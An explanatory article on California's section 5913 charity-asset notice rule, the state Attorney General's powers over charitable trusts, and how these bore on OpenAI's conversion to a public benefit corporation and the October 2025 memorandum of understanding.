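# California Corporations Code Section 5913 and the Attorney General's Review of OpenAI

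## Charitable assets in California and OpenAI's changing structure

Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires charities organized as nonprofit public benefit corporations to notify the state's Attorney General in writing at least 20 days before they dispose of all or substantially all of their assets. The rule came up in the dispute over OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, because a charity, OpenAI, Inc., sits at the top of its structure. The charity moved staff and technology into a for-profit company in 2019, and in October 2025 that company became a new corporation with ordinary shares. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation but has always had its headquarters in California, which raises the question of whether it must notify the California Attorney General before it parts with its main assets.

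Part of the difficulty is that two kinds of corporation have similar names. A nonprofit public benefit corporation is a California corporation formed for public or charitable purposes, with no owners entitled to its profits. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, whose charter also names a public benefit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In California's charity statutes, "public benefit corporations" means the nonprofit kind.

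In California law, a foreign corporation is one formed under the law of another state or country. OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation, is a foreign nonprofit corporation because it was formed in Delaware.

### Why a charity's assets are held in trust

California courts treat a charity as bound in how it uses donations even when donors put no terms in writing, which they seldom do. The leading case began as a tax dispute. Pacific Home, a nonprofit California corporation with ties to the Methodist Church, ran a home for about 350 elderly people in Los Angeles and sought a refund of three years of property tax. To qualify for the exemption, it had to show that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes. The county and the city objected that its articles of incorporation contained no such dedication, and that the home could amend them to add other purposes.

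In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), the California Supreme Court ruled for Pacific Home. It held that when a corporation exists solely for charitable purposes, its declared purposes are enough to place all its property in charitable trust, even if no donor mentioned a trust. Amending the articles would not free property the home already owned from that trust. Only property acquired after the amendment could go to the new purposes, and the Attorney General would have a duty to sue if the home diverted the older property.

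A charitable trust in this sense is the legal duty to use property for the purposes for which the corporation holds it. The trust need not be a separate fund with its own deed, and the corporation still holds title to the property and manages it.

The word "solely" in that rule mattered in a later case, *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), about a club called Medicine Lodge. The club bought some thirty acres of rural land in 1944 for $4,000. By 1960 it had five members left and the land was worth more than $300,000, and in 1961 the club dissolved and gave the land to those members. Attorney General Thomas Lynch sued to have the land declared trust property. He won a judgment when the members' lawyers failed to appear at a hearing, but it was set aside, and the California Supreme Court upheld the order setting it aside. The justices repeated the *Pacific Home* rule and said that purely charitable articles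 would have settled the question. But Medicine Lodge's articles also listed entertainments, excursions and friendship among members as aims in their own right, so a court had to look at how the club had behaved. The justices left that for trial.

The wording of OpenAI's founding certificate is closer to that of Pacific Home's articles, since its stated purposes are exclusively charitable or educational. But both precedents concerned California corporations, and neither court had to address a Delaware one. OpenAI's lawyers also did not concede that all of its assets were held in trust. In May 2025 they noted that the parties to a lawsuit were still litigating whether early donations from co-founder Elon Musk had created an enforceable trust.

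### Why the Attorney General enforces it

A private trust has named beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves, but a charity's beneficiaries are a whole community or some indefinite part of it, so ordinarily none of them can sue on their own behalf. OpenAI's beneficiaries are about as indefinite a group as possible. The Delaware Department of Justice identified them as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Delaware Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of that state's nonprofits.

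The California Supreme Court's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) gives this as the reason the state's Attorney General oversees charities for the public, a practice that goes back to the early common law. The court said donors also have an interest, because a charity must use their gifts for the purposes for which it received them. But to challenge what a charity does with its property, a person generally needs a definite stake in it, such as that of a trustee or someone to whom the property might revert. Ordinary donors and members of the public don't have such a stake.

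The Attorney General's role is primary but not exclusive. In *Holt*, three trustees of an osteopathic college sued the other 23, who they believed were turning it into an ordinary medical school. The Attorney General had reviewed the plan, found no harm to the public interest and declined to act. The court let the three trustees proceed. It said the Attorney General had used the wrong test, because a charity's assets must go to the purposes for which the charity received them, not just to something good for the public. The court also observed that an Attorney General may never hear of misconduct inside a charity, or may not know the charity well enough to understand its significance.

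The Attorney General's main statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act), which starts at section 12580 of the Government Code. The Act's definition of a "charitable corporation", in *Government Code section 12582.1* (1959), covers nonprofits organized under California law for charitable purposes and similar foreign corporations that do business or hold property in the state for such purposes. Under *Government Code section 12585*, a charitable corporation must register with the Attorney General within 30 days of first receiving property.

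Once a charity falls under the Act, *Government Code section 12588* allows the Attorney General to investigate its transactions and relationships to check whether it is carrying out the purposes in its articles. He may summon anyone connected with the matter to give information under oath, and may demand books, papers and evidence of assets and debts. *Government Code section 12591* allows him to sue to secure compliance. It also bars any court from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless the Attorney General is a party to the case, so a charity cannot get a judge to release its assets without his involvement.

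*Government Code section 12598* gives the Attorney General "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. It lists the laws he may enforce, including the division of the Corporations Code that begins at section 5000 and contains section 5913. If he brings an enforcement action, he is entitled to recover reasonable attorney's fees and costs, including expert costs, from the defendants. A charity may recover its own costs if the court finds that his suit was frivolous or in bad faith. He can also refuse, suspend or revoke a charity's registration when it violates the Act.

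Sections 12588, 12591 and 12598 do not require a charity to ask permission for a transaction, and they impose no waiting period. To stop a deal under these sections, the Attorney General has to learn of it, investigate, and then persuade the charity to abandon it or a judge to block it.

### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI, Inc. filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, as a nonprofit without stock. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to step in, reproduces the main clauses. The corporation's specific purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it would seek to release that technology as open source "when applicable". Its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and no part of its income or assets could benefit a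 director, an officer or any private person. At this point, one board controlled all of OpenAI, and the nonprofit owned whatever its donors gave and its researchers produced.

The nonprofit registered to do business in California on 7 January 2016, applied for federal tax exemption that September, and registered with the Attorney General's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017. These filings did not change control or ownership. Donations and grants reached almost $50 million in 2018.

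OpenAI says that by 2018 its board had concluded that donations could never pay for the computing power its research needed. In March 2019, it created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit. The first investors were limited to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A limited liability company later replaced the partnership, and the term "capped-profit company" covers both.

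Accounts differ on how much the nonprofit transferred. According to the petition, it moved its staff, its work product to date, most of its operations and its computing resources. OpenAI's lawyers wrote only of "certain assets". They said the nonprofit received in return a capped equity stake equal to the assets' fair market value, which the board had based on an independent valuation, and a residual stake in any profits left after the caps. After the transfer, most of the research operation belonged to a company in which the nonprofit held stakes. In 2025, OpenAI described the two stakes as the nonprofit's principal charitable assets.

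On paper, the nonprofit kept control of the capped-profit company. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the manager entity with the power to govern the company, and the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) pointed out that the nonprofit's accounts reflected little of this control. The nonprofit's most recent public filing showed about $18.5 million in assets, while a sale of employee stock in late 2023 valued the capped-profit company at $86 billion.

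**2020 to 2023.** In 2020 the nonprofit restated its certificate, changing its purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It also replaced the line about open source with a promise to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit. Meanwhile, Microsoft invested about $13 billion in the capped-profit company. The full terms are not public, but according to the petition, which relies on press and investor reports, Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that, up to a cap, with about 2% going to the nonprofit in the meantime. If those figures are right, the nonprofit's residual stake would be worth a great deal only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

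In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return and most of the staff threatened to leave. He was back within days, and some of the directors who had voted him out left the board. OpenAI's legal structure did not change. Public Citizen took his reinstatement as a sign that the business was now running the charity. OpenAI answers that Microsoft has never controlled it and has never held a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it had a nonvoting observer there for less than a year.

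In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, reportedly on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless it restructured within two years. On 27 December it published a plan to convert the capped-profit company into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent advisers and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. CalMatters reported at the time that OpenAI had stopped short of saying that control would move from the nonprofit, but the quoted words are hard to read any other way. The Delaware Department of Justice later said this first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. OpenAI never carried out the plan, and the nonprofit continued to control the capped-profit company and hold its two stakes.

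After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The conversion to a PBC would go ahead, but the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would be a large shareholder. This was also only a plan, and the 2019 structure remained in force for the next five months.

In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object, and OpenAI carried out the recapitalization. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group Public Benefit Corporation (PBC), which the nonprofit still controls, as Fortune (2025) reported. The caps on investors' profits ended, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Under OpenAI's May plan, the nonprofit exchanged its capped and residual stakes for an equity stake in the PBC. It therefore lost its claim on all profits above the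 caps and became a shareholder alongside the investors.

The nonprofit now controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, and the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval before it sells material assets or amends its mission. These powers last as long as the nonprofit holds the Class N stock, and the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give it up. A separate provision in the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, rather than balance it against other interests as Delaware law usually requires.

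## How the section 5913 notice works

The California legislature added section 5913 to the Corporations Code in 1978, in the same act that created the state's present rules for nonprofit public benefit corporations. The current text, in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5913*, requires a corporation to give the 20 days' written notice before it parts with all or substantially all of its assets, whether it sells, exchanges, leases, transfers or conveys them or disposes of them in some other way.

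"Corporation" in section 5913 means a nonprofit public benefit corporation, because the section is in the part of the Code that governs those corporations. Religious corporations have had a matching rule since 1979. Section 5913 does not mention charities formed in other states, so its application to OpenAI is uncertain.

The list of verbs covers much more than sales. A charity must also give notice if it leases out its only building, even though it keeps the title, or if it swaps its assets for shares. Section 5911, as published in Justia's *2009 California Corporations Code* (2009), expressly lets a charity take payment in securities, including those of an out-of-state business corporation. Notice is required regardless of the price or the buyer, so a sale at full value to another charity needs it too. Mortgages are not on the list because they fall under section 5910, which leaves the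 decision to the board.

The rule has four exceptions:

- **Ordinary business.** A charity need not give notice of a transaction "in the usual and regular course of its activities". A charity that builds houses and sells them to poor families could presumably sell this year's houses without writing to the Attorney General, even if they were nearly everything it owned. Neither the section nor the regulations define the phrase, so the charity has to judge for itself.
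- **Waiver.** The Attorney General can excuse a particular transaction in writing.
- **Health facilities.** Sections 5914 and 5920 cover most large transfers by nonprofits that run hospitals and similar facilities, and they are much stricter.
- **Political committees.** A public benefit corporation that is a campaign committee and files the campaign statements the law requires of it is exempt. This exception is absent from the 2009 text, and Counsel Stack's *California § 5913* dates the section's latest amendment to 2011.

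### The 75% test

A transaction involves "substantially all" of a charity's assets if it covers at least 75% of the value of everything the charity holds. This definition is in section 328.1 of title 11 of the California Code of Regulations, one of the rules in the California Attorney General's *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*. The charity must calculate the percentage using both book value (what its accounts show) and fair market value, and must give notice if either result reaches 75%.

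Market value and book value can differ widely, especially for property that a charity bought long ago. For example, a hypothetical charity has assets with a market value of $10 million and a book value of $4 million. It wants to sell a building with a market value of $7 million and a book value of $3.2 million. The building is 70% of the charity's assets by market value, which is below the threshold, but 80% by book value, so the charity must give notice.

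The 75% can be measured against what the charity holds when it gives notice or what it held at any time in the previous six months. Suppose a donor gives the same charity $2 million in cash a month before the sale. Total book value rises to $6 million, so the building drops to 53% of the charity's assets by book value and 58% by market value. The charity still has to give notice, because the building was 80% of its book value within the past six months.

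Splitting the sale doesn't avoid the notice requirement either. Say the charity divides the building into two equal units and sells them to the same buyer under two contracts, a month apart. Each unit is 35% of the charity's original total assets by market value and 40% by book value. But section 328.1 treats related transactions as one, so the charity has to add the units together, which brings the sale back to 80% by book value.

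Whether two transactions are related depends on the circumstances. The regulation lists four things the Attorney General will look at, and he may consider others:

- whether the parties to the transactions are the same or affiliated
- whether one transaction will go through only if the other does
- whether the charity has taken steps to wind down or dissolve
- whether its debts significantly outweigh its assets.

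In the invented case the common buyer would probably be enough. Two sales to unconnected buyers, for unconnected reasons, would be a closer call.

Section 328.1 also sets the standard for a waiver. The Attorney General may grant one if he determines that the transaction poses no risk to the public interest and that the cost to the charity of giving notice outweighs the potential benefit to the public. The charity must send him all the material facts with its request, which is most of the work of preparing a notice, so a waiver mainly saves it the wait.

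### How the definition came about

For section 5913's first 45 years, no regulation defined "substantially all." The Attorney General's office informally told charities to use a 75% threshold, according to a California Bankers Association letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 900 (Reyes)* (2021). The committee added that no published case dealt with the phrase.

AB 900 was a bill to extend the 20-day notice to trustees of charitable trusts, many of which are banks. The bankers wanted to know exactly when the duty would apply, so they asked for a threshold of 75% of current fair market value, measured when the trustee gives notice. The committee's analysis opposed an exact figure on the grounds that a trustee could avoid the duty by selling slightly less, and that a trustee in a borderline case could send the notice at minimal cost.

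According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *New Reporting Duties for CA Charitable Trustees* (2023), lawmakers compromised by requiring the Attorney General to address the matter in regulations. In early 2022, his office issued an *Invitation for Preliminary Comments on Proposed Rulemaking*, which asked in particular how to define the phrase, both for trusts and in section 5913. The bill was about trusts, but it also led to a definition for corporations. The proposed text followed on 21 October 2022, according to Chiodini's *Selected 2022 Developments in Nonprofit Organizations Law and Nonprofit Organizations Committee Highlights* (2023).

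The California Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state agencies' regulations, approved section 328.1 on 19 June 2023, after the Department of Justice, headed by the Attorney General, resubmitted it. The regulation took effect on 1 October 2023. According to the office's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2023), it was meant to clarify when charities must give notice and to set a standard for waiver requests.

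The bankers got the 75% threshold they proposed, but not the rest of their wording. Their version had no book-value test and no look-back, and would have counted only the assets held on the day of the notice. The added provisions address much of what had worried the committee. A charity can still sell 74% of its assets without notice if that figure holds on both measures and over the whole six months, and the charity makes no related sale.

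### Filing the notice

A charity files its notice electronically through the Attorney General's Nonprofit Transactions web page. The notice must contain enough written information for the Attorney General to evaluate the transaction. It must also give the transaction's time, date and place, and state whether the charity wants an approval, a waiver or some other action.

The notice must also include all material facts, which the regulations define as facts a reasonable person would consider important in deciding whether to go ahead. Known or expected opposition counts as a material fact, so a charity must disclose any opposition to the sale from its members or neighbors.

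The charity must provide more information if someone affiliated with it could gain from the deal, directly or indirectly. It must then describe the goods or services involved, give their price and estimated market value, and explain how the deal benefits the charity. It must also say whether the board has approved the deal and on what factual basis, what the interested person disclosed, and why the board rejected any alternatives it considered, with a description of each.

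A notice without all the required information is "incomplete and not deemed filed", so the 20 days don't start until the charity supplies what is missing. The Attorney General's office acknowledges each notice by email, but the email doesn't mean that the notice is complete or that the 20 days have begun. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend or holiday counts as filed on the next business day.

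The notice and any response from the Attorney General then go into the charity's public file at the Registry of Charities and Fundraisers in Sacramento. A charity can ask him to keep confidential documents, such as trade secrets, out of the file, and he decides whether to agree. Outsiders may first learn of the deal from the file, and they can use it to press him to act.

### What the Attorney General can do in 20 days

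Section 5913 requires a charity to notify the Attorney General, but not to get his consent. Once the 20 days are over, the charity may close the deal even if he hasn't replied. The regulations don't require him to answer a section 5913 notice, although they do require an answer when a charity asks him to approve a deal with one of its own directors. His office tries to answer those requests within 60 days. His silence on a section 5913 notice doesn't count as approval, and nothing in the section stops him from suing later.

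During the 20 days, the Attorney General can use his general powers under the Supervision Act to demand documents and testimony, and he can ask a court to block the transaction. That is not long to investigate a complicated deal and prepare a lawsuit, and section 5913 does not let him extend the period. He can, however, find fault with the notice, or threaten to object and use that threat to negotiate.

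He did both in the sale of Cathay Manor, a 16-story block of 268 apartments for elderly and disabled people in Los Angeles. The details come from his later complaint, *People v. C.C.O.A. Housing Corporation* (2024), and are one side's account. The charity that owned the block had left its two elevators out of order for weeks in 2021, trapping many residents. In January 2023, the charity settled with the federal housing department, paying a $1.5 million penalty and agreeing to sell the block. That March, it agreed to a sale to another nonprofit for $97 million, with $27 million due at closing and the rest about two years later.

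The charity sent its section 5913 notice on 24 April 2023. Four days later the Attorney General told it that the notice was defective, and it didn't send a new one until 15 May. That moved the earliest closing date from the middle of May to early June. The charity also told the Attorney General that it had no plan for the money. On 13 June the two signed an agreement in which he waived his objections on the single condition that the proceeds, after debts and running costs, go into an account that the charity could not draw on without his written approval. The sale closed two days later, and about $8 million went into the account.

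The Attorney General therefore got a say over the money but no power to refuse the sale. The complaint doesn't include the charity's reasons for agreeing, but probably neither the charity nor the buyer wanted to close a $97 million deal at the risk of a lawsuit. In December 2024 the Attorney General sued the charity and its directors anyway, for breach of fiduciary duty and of charitable trust, and asked the court to remove the directors and dissolve the corporation. He alleged that the charity was by then running no programs and leaving its money unused.

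### If a charity gives no notice

Section 5913 sets no penalty for a missed notice and doesn't void a sale made without notice. No published decision appears to settle how a missed notice alone affects a sale. The Attorney General would have to rely on his general powers to sue or to act against the charity's registration.

Under the 2009 text of section 5912, a charity's secretary may attach a certificate to the deed stating that the board approved the transaction and that the charity gave any notice section 5913 requires. The certificate is conclusive in favor of a buyer who paid in good faith and didn't know of a trust restriction on the property or a breach of it. A careful buyer will therefore want one, but a secretary can't honestly sign one if the charity skipped the notice. This may do more to make charities comply than the distant prospect of a lawsuit.

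Undoing a finished sale is harder than stopping one. Charities' asset sales are subject to section 5142, which allows lawsuits for breach of a charitable trust. The parallel rule for mutual benefit corporations (nonprofits that serve their own members, such as homeowners' associations) limits when courts can interfere with contracts already under way. According to the text on FindHOALaw, a court may cancel or block a contract only if that would be fair. In addition, either every signer must be a party to the lawsuit, or no signer can have already paid in good faith without knowing of the trust.

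Without a notice, the Attorney General may not learn of a transfer until the property is gone. The California Judges Association told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this happened "far too often" with charitable trusts, and that the statute of limitations could then prevent legal action. Trustees then had no duty to give notice. In a 2014 case, the Attorney General went to court in Napa County to remove the trustees of an education trust and recover land that the trust had improperly sold to one of them.

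### Health facilities and Blue Cross of California

Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5914* requires a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility to get the Attorney General's written consent before signing an agreement to transfer a "material amount" of its assets to a for-profit company. The section also covers transfers of control, including a change in board members that shifts voting control, even if no property moves. It expressly applies to foreign nonprofit corporations, which section 5913 does not mention.

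The Attorney General has 90 days to consent, consent with conditions or refuse. He can add 45 days if he needs outside advice, the parties substantially change the deal after the first public meeting, or the deal involves a health system that serves several communities. The California Attorney General's *Corporations Code* compilation sets out the rest of the procedure. He must hold at least one public meeting in the county where the facility is. He considers, among other things, whether the price is fair market value, whether any private person would profit improperly, and whether the charity will use the proceeds for the purposes of its trust. He can hire experts at the charity's expense. If someone breaks his conditions, he can get a court order to enforce them and recover his legal fees.

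The legislature added these rules in 1996, the year a long dispute over the nonprofit health insurer Blue Cross of California ended. In 1993 Blue Cross moved into for-profit business by selling the public a 20% stake in its subsidiary WellPoint, as the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off* reported. According to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013), the state's Department of Corporations allowed the transaction without requiring any formal distribution of assets to charity. In 1994 the department decided that this had been a mistake.

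Blue Cross offered $100 million. The conversion needed approval from Gary Mendoza, the Corporations Commissioner, who rejected the offer as far too small for what the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. A larger settlement depended on a merger that collapsed in December 1995, and a leading assemblyman asked the Attorney General and Mendoza to sue if necessary. Mendoza maintained that Blue Cross still owed the public the money. In 1996, two new health foundations received Blue Cross's assets, worth over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, about 32 times the first offer.

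Mendoza could hold out for as long as the talks took because the conversion needed his approval. An Attorney General with only a section 5913 notice would have had to go to court within 20 days to stop the same deal, or try to recover the money afterwards. The department also had the power to approve or refuse in 1993, but it let the first transaction through.

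## What the Attorney General did in the OpenAI review

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated OpenAI's restructuring plan, refused to let Elon Musk sue over it in the state's name, negotiated changes, and on 27 October 2025 signed an agreement not to object. Bonta never sued to stop the restructuring. The agreement relies on the Supervision Act and does not mention section 5913.

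### The first complaints and the December 2024 letter

Public Citizen wrote to Bonta on 9 January 2024, about seven weeks after Sam Altman's return as chief executive. It asked him to investigate whether the capped-profit company now controlled the nonprofit. If it did, the group wanted him to seek the nonprofit's dissolution and make sure its assets went to another charity. The letter cited section 12598 of the Supervision Act and sections 6510 and 6511 of the Corporations Code. The two Corporations Code sections let the Attorney General sue to dissolve a nonprofit for persistent mismanagement or for failing to carry out its purposes. The letter did not cite section 5913. At that point, OpenAI had announced no transaction that might need a notice.

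More letters followed, including one in which Public Citizen pointed to the Attorney General's power to investigate under section 12588. On 30 September 2024, after press reports that OpenAI planned to convert, Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's assets must stay with charity and named Blue Cross of California as the main precedent. According to CalMatters, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, estimated that a for-profit OpenAI should pay at least $30 billion just for the control the nonprofit would give up.

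It is unclear when Bonta's review began. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, which the California Department of Justice released on 28 October 2025, he said his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half". Taken literally, that puts the start at about April 2024, some five months before the press reported a plan to convert. He may have been rounding, or his office may have started with the complaints about control.

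The first formal step on record is a letter of 6 December 2024 from Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin, which described the investigation as ongoing. According to CalMatters, he asked OpenAI for its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and details of how it meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, with a deadline of 8 January 2025. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December, three weeks after the letter. The Attorney General's office later declined to say whether OpenAI had replied on time.

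As legal grounds, Lamerdin cited the clauses in OpenAI's articles under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and his office's responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust. The wording of the second ground is close to that of section 12598. Press accounts mention no other ground, so it is unconfirmed whether the letter also cited section 5913. His questions cover much of what a charity would have to include in a section 5913 notice, but the Attorney General can ask them of any charity he supervises.

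### Musk's request to sue for the state

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. His amended complaint that November included a claim under section 5233 of the Corporations Code, which deals with self-dealing by a charity's directors. Only the Attorney General, the corporation, its members, directors and officers, and "any person granted relator status by the Attorney General" can sue under that section. A relator is a private person who sues in the state's name with the Attorney General's permission. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis in 2023, so they asked Bonta for relator status.

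The plaintiffs in the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit named the Attorney General as a defendant after he didn't respond to their efforts to bring him in as a plaintiff. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that he asked the court to dismiss him. He relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many suits in federal court, and argued that the complaint stated no claim against him.

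Bonta had still not decided on relator status when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 4 March 2025. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) dismissed the self-dealing claim because Musk and Zilis had no standing to bring it. Musk's main claim, for breach of charitable trust, could continue without the Attorney General's permission because she accepted that he could sue as a settlor, meaning a person who creates a trust. She called it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a trust, so she refused to block the conversion but offered an early trial.

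Supervising Deputy Attorney General Caitlin Noble refused the request in a letter on 14 April, writing that it did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), she added that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use", while a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. Two months earlier, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. Press accounts of the letter do not quote any statute. Both of Noble's reasons concerned Musk's fitness to represent the public and did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law.

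OpenAI's lawyers gave the letter to the court the next day. Musk's side answered that Noble had misunderstood both Musk's complaint and the investor group (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*). They also called the decision preliminary. In June, Noble told them there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" (MLex, 2025, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*). The lawsuit continued without the state and later went to trial.

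### The negotiations

OpenAI dropped its first plan on 5 May 2025, while the nonprofits' petition was before Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings. Neither had gone to court. Both offices then spent almost six months on the revised plan.

Most of what is known about those months comes from leaks. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives were considering moving the company out of California, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Finalizes Restructuring With Nonprofit In Control, State AG OKs It*. A later Journal report, summarized in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, described a call in which Altman told Bonta that OpenAI would neither leave the state nor sue it if he blocked the deal. The report also said Bonta's office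 had been prepared to sue.

The bargaining shaped the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (MOU, 2025), which ended the review. Six of its nine opening recitals are about OpenAI's ties to California or what it will do for the state, such as creating jobs and paying taxes. Another cites the Supervision Act as the legal basis for the Attorney General's responsibility for charitable assets, and states that the Act covers foreign nonprofit corporations "such as" OpenAI. The MOU doesn't cite the Corporations Code.

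### The October notices

According to the MOU, OpenAI gave notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025. The MOU doesn't name the law that OpenAI gave notice under or explain why there were two dates. The dates were a Friday and the following Monday, so the second notice may have supplied something missing from the first.

The two sides signed on 27 October. The restructuring was complete on 28 October, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan. That was 18 days after the first notice and 15 days after the second. If section 5913 applied and Bonta had not waived the waiting period, OpenAI could not have completed the restructuring until 30 October, or 2 November if only the second notice counted.

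Neither notice appears to be public, and no written waiver has been found, so any explanation of the gap is inference. Perhaps neither side thought section 5913 applied to a Delaware nonprofit, which would fit the recital about foreign corporations. But the sections of the Supervision Act named in that recital don't require notice of a transaction, so OpenAI would have given notice voluntarily, at the office's request, or under some law the MOU doesn't mention.

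Alternatively, Bonta may have waived the rest of the 20 days. The MOU he signed might be read as a waiver because he agrees in it not to object, but in its last paragraph he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". He could have signed a separate waiver earlier. The missing days probably made little practical difference to him, since his office had been studying the restructuring for more than a year.

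### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's promise in the MOU is that he "shall not object to the Recapitalization". The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, headlined its report *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025), but the MOU never uses the word "approve" for his decision. His promise depends on several conditions:

- OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material.
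- Nothing about the business changed enough to make that information out of date.
- The nonprofit's board approved the deal.
- The terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

Outsiders can't easily check the last condition. Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's new stake at 26% of the PBC's common equity, worth about $130 billion, compared with a reported $30 billion under discussion in January 2025. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms of the warrant or the old caps, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether the exchange was fair.

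The MOU also does not change either side's rights in other transactions or lawsuits. It can end only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the MOU "a hastily arranged deal" that could not cleanse unlawful conduct.

For the future, the nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

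- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the PBC's directors or materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The Attorney General can hire experts to review such a change, and the nonprofit must reimburse his reasonable costs. The filing rules are the same as those for section 5913 notices, including the rule that an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. Despite their similar lengths, the two duties differ in other ways.

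| | 21-day notice in the MOU | Section 5913 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the four changes above | Disposal of all or substantially all of a charity's assets |
| Deadline | 21 days before the nonprofit consents | 20 days before the disposal |
| Expert costs | The nonprofit pays | No provision |
| Power to refuse | None stated | None |
| Source | Contract | Statute |

The MOU's list does not include asset sales. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, but the nonprofit does not have to tell the Attorney General unless the sale causes one of the four changes. The nonprofit could also apparently sell its whole 26% stake without giving the 21-day notice, as long as it kept the Class N shares that give it control.

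The control that the MOU protects is also limited. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, but Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Delaware ran a parallel review. Jennings opened it on 9 October 2024, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, and issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Her conditions largely match California's on control, mission and safety.

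### The first year under the agreement

The MOU gave OpenAI a year to have at least one nonprofit director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who does not also sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That made two such directors out of 11, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026. The MOU's wording is "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which on a strict reading means someone already on the board in October 2025. Christiano joined later, but even the *Report Card* counts the requirement as met.

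Its main complaint is that the other nine directors still owe duties to both the charity and the business. It also objects to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders hold personal stakes, including a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the MOU.

Not For Private Gain (2026) looked at whether the nonprofit was using its powers and found mixed evidence. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. But the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The coalition asked OpenAI to say in its first annual mission report, which the MOU requires, whether the nonprofit's Class N powers would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI does not appear to have replied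 publicly to either assessment.

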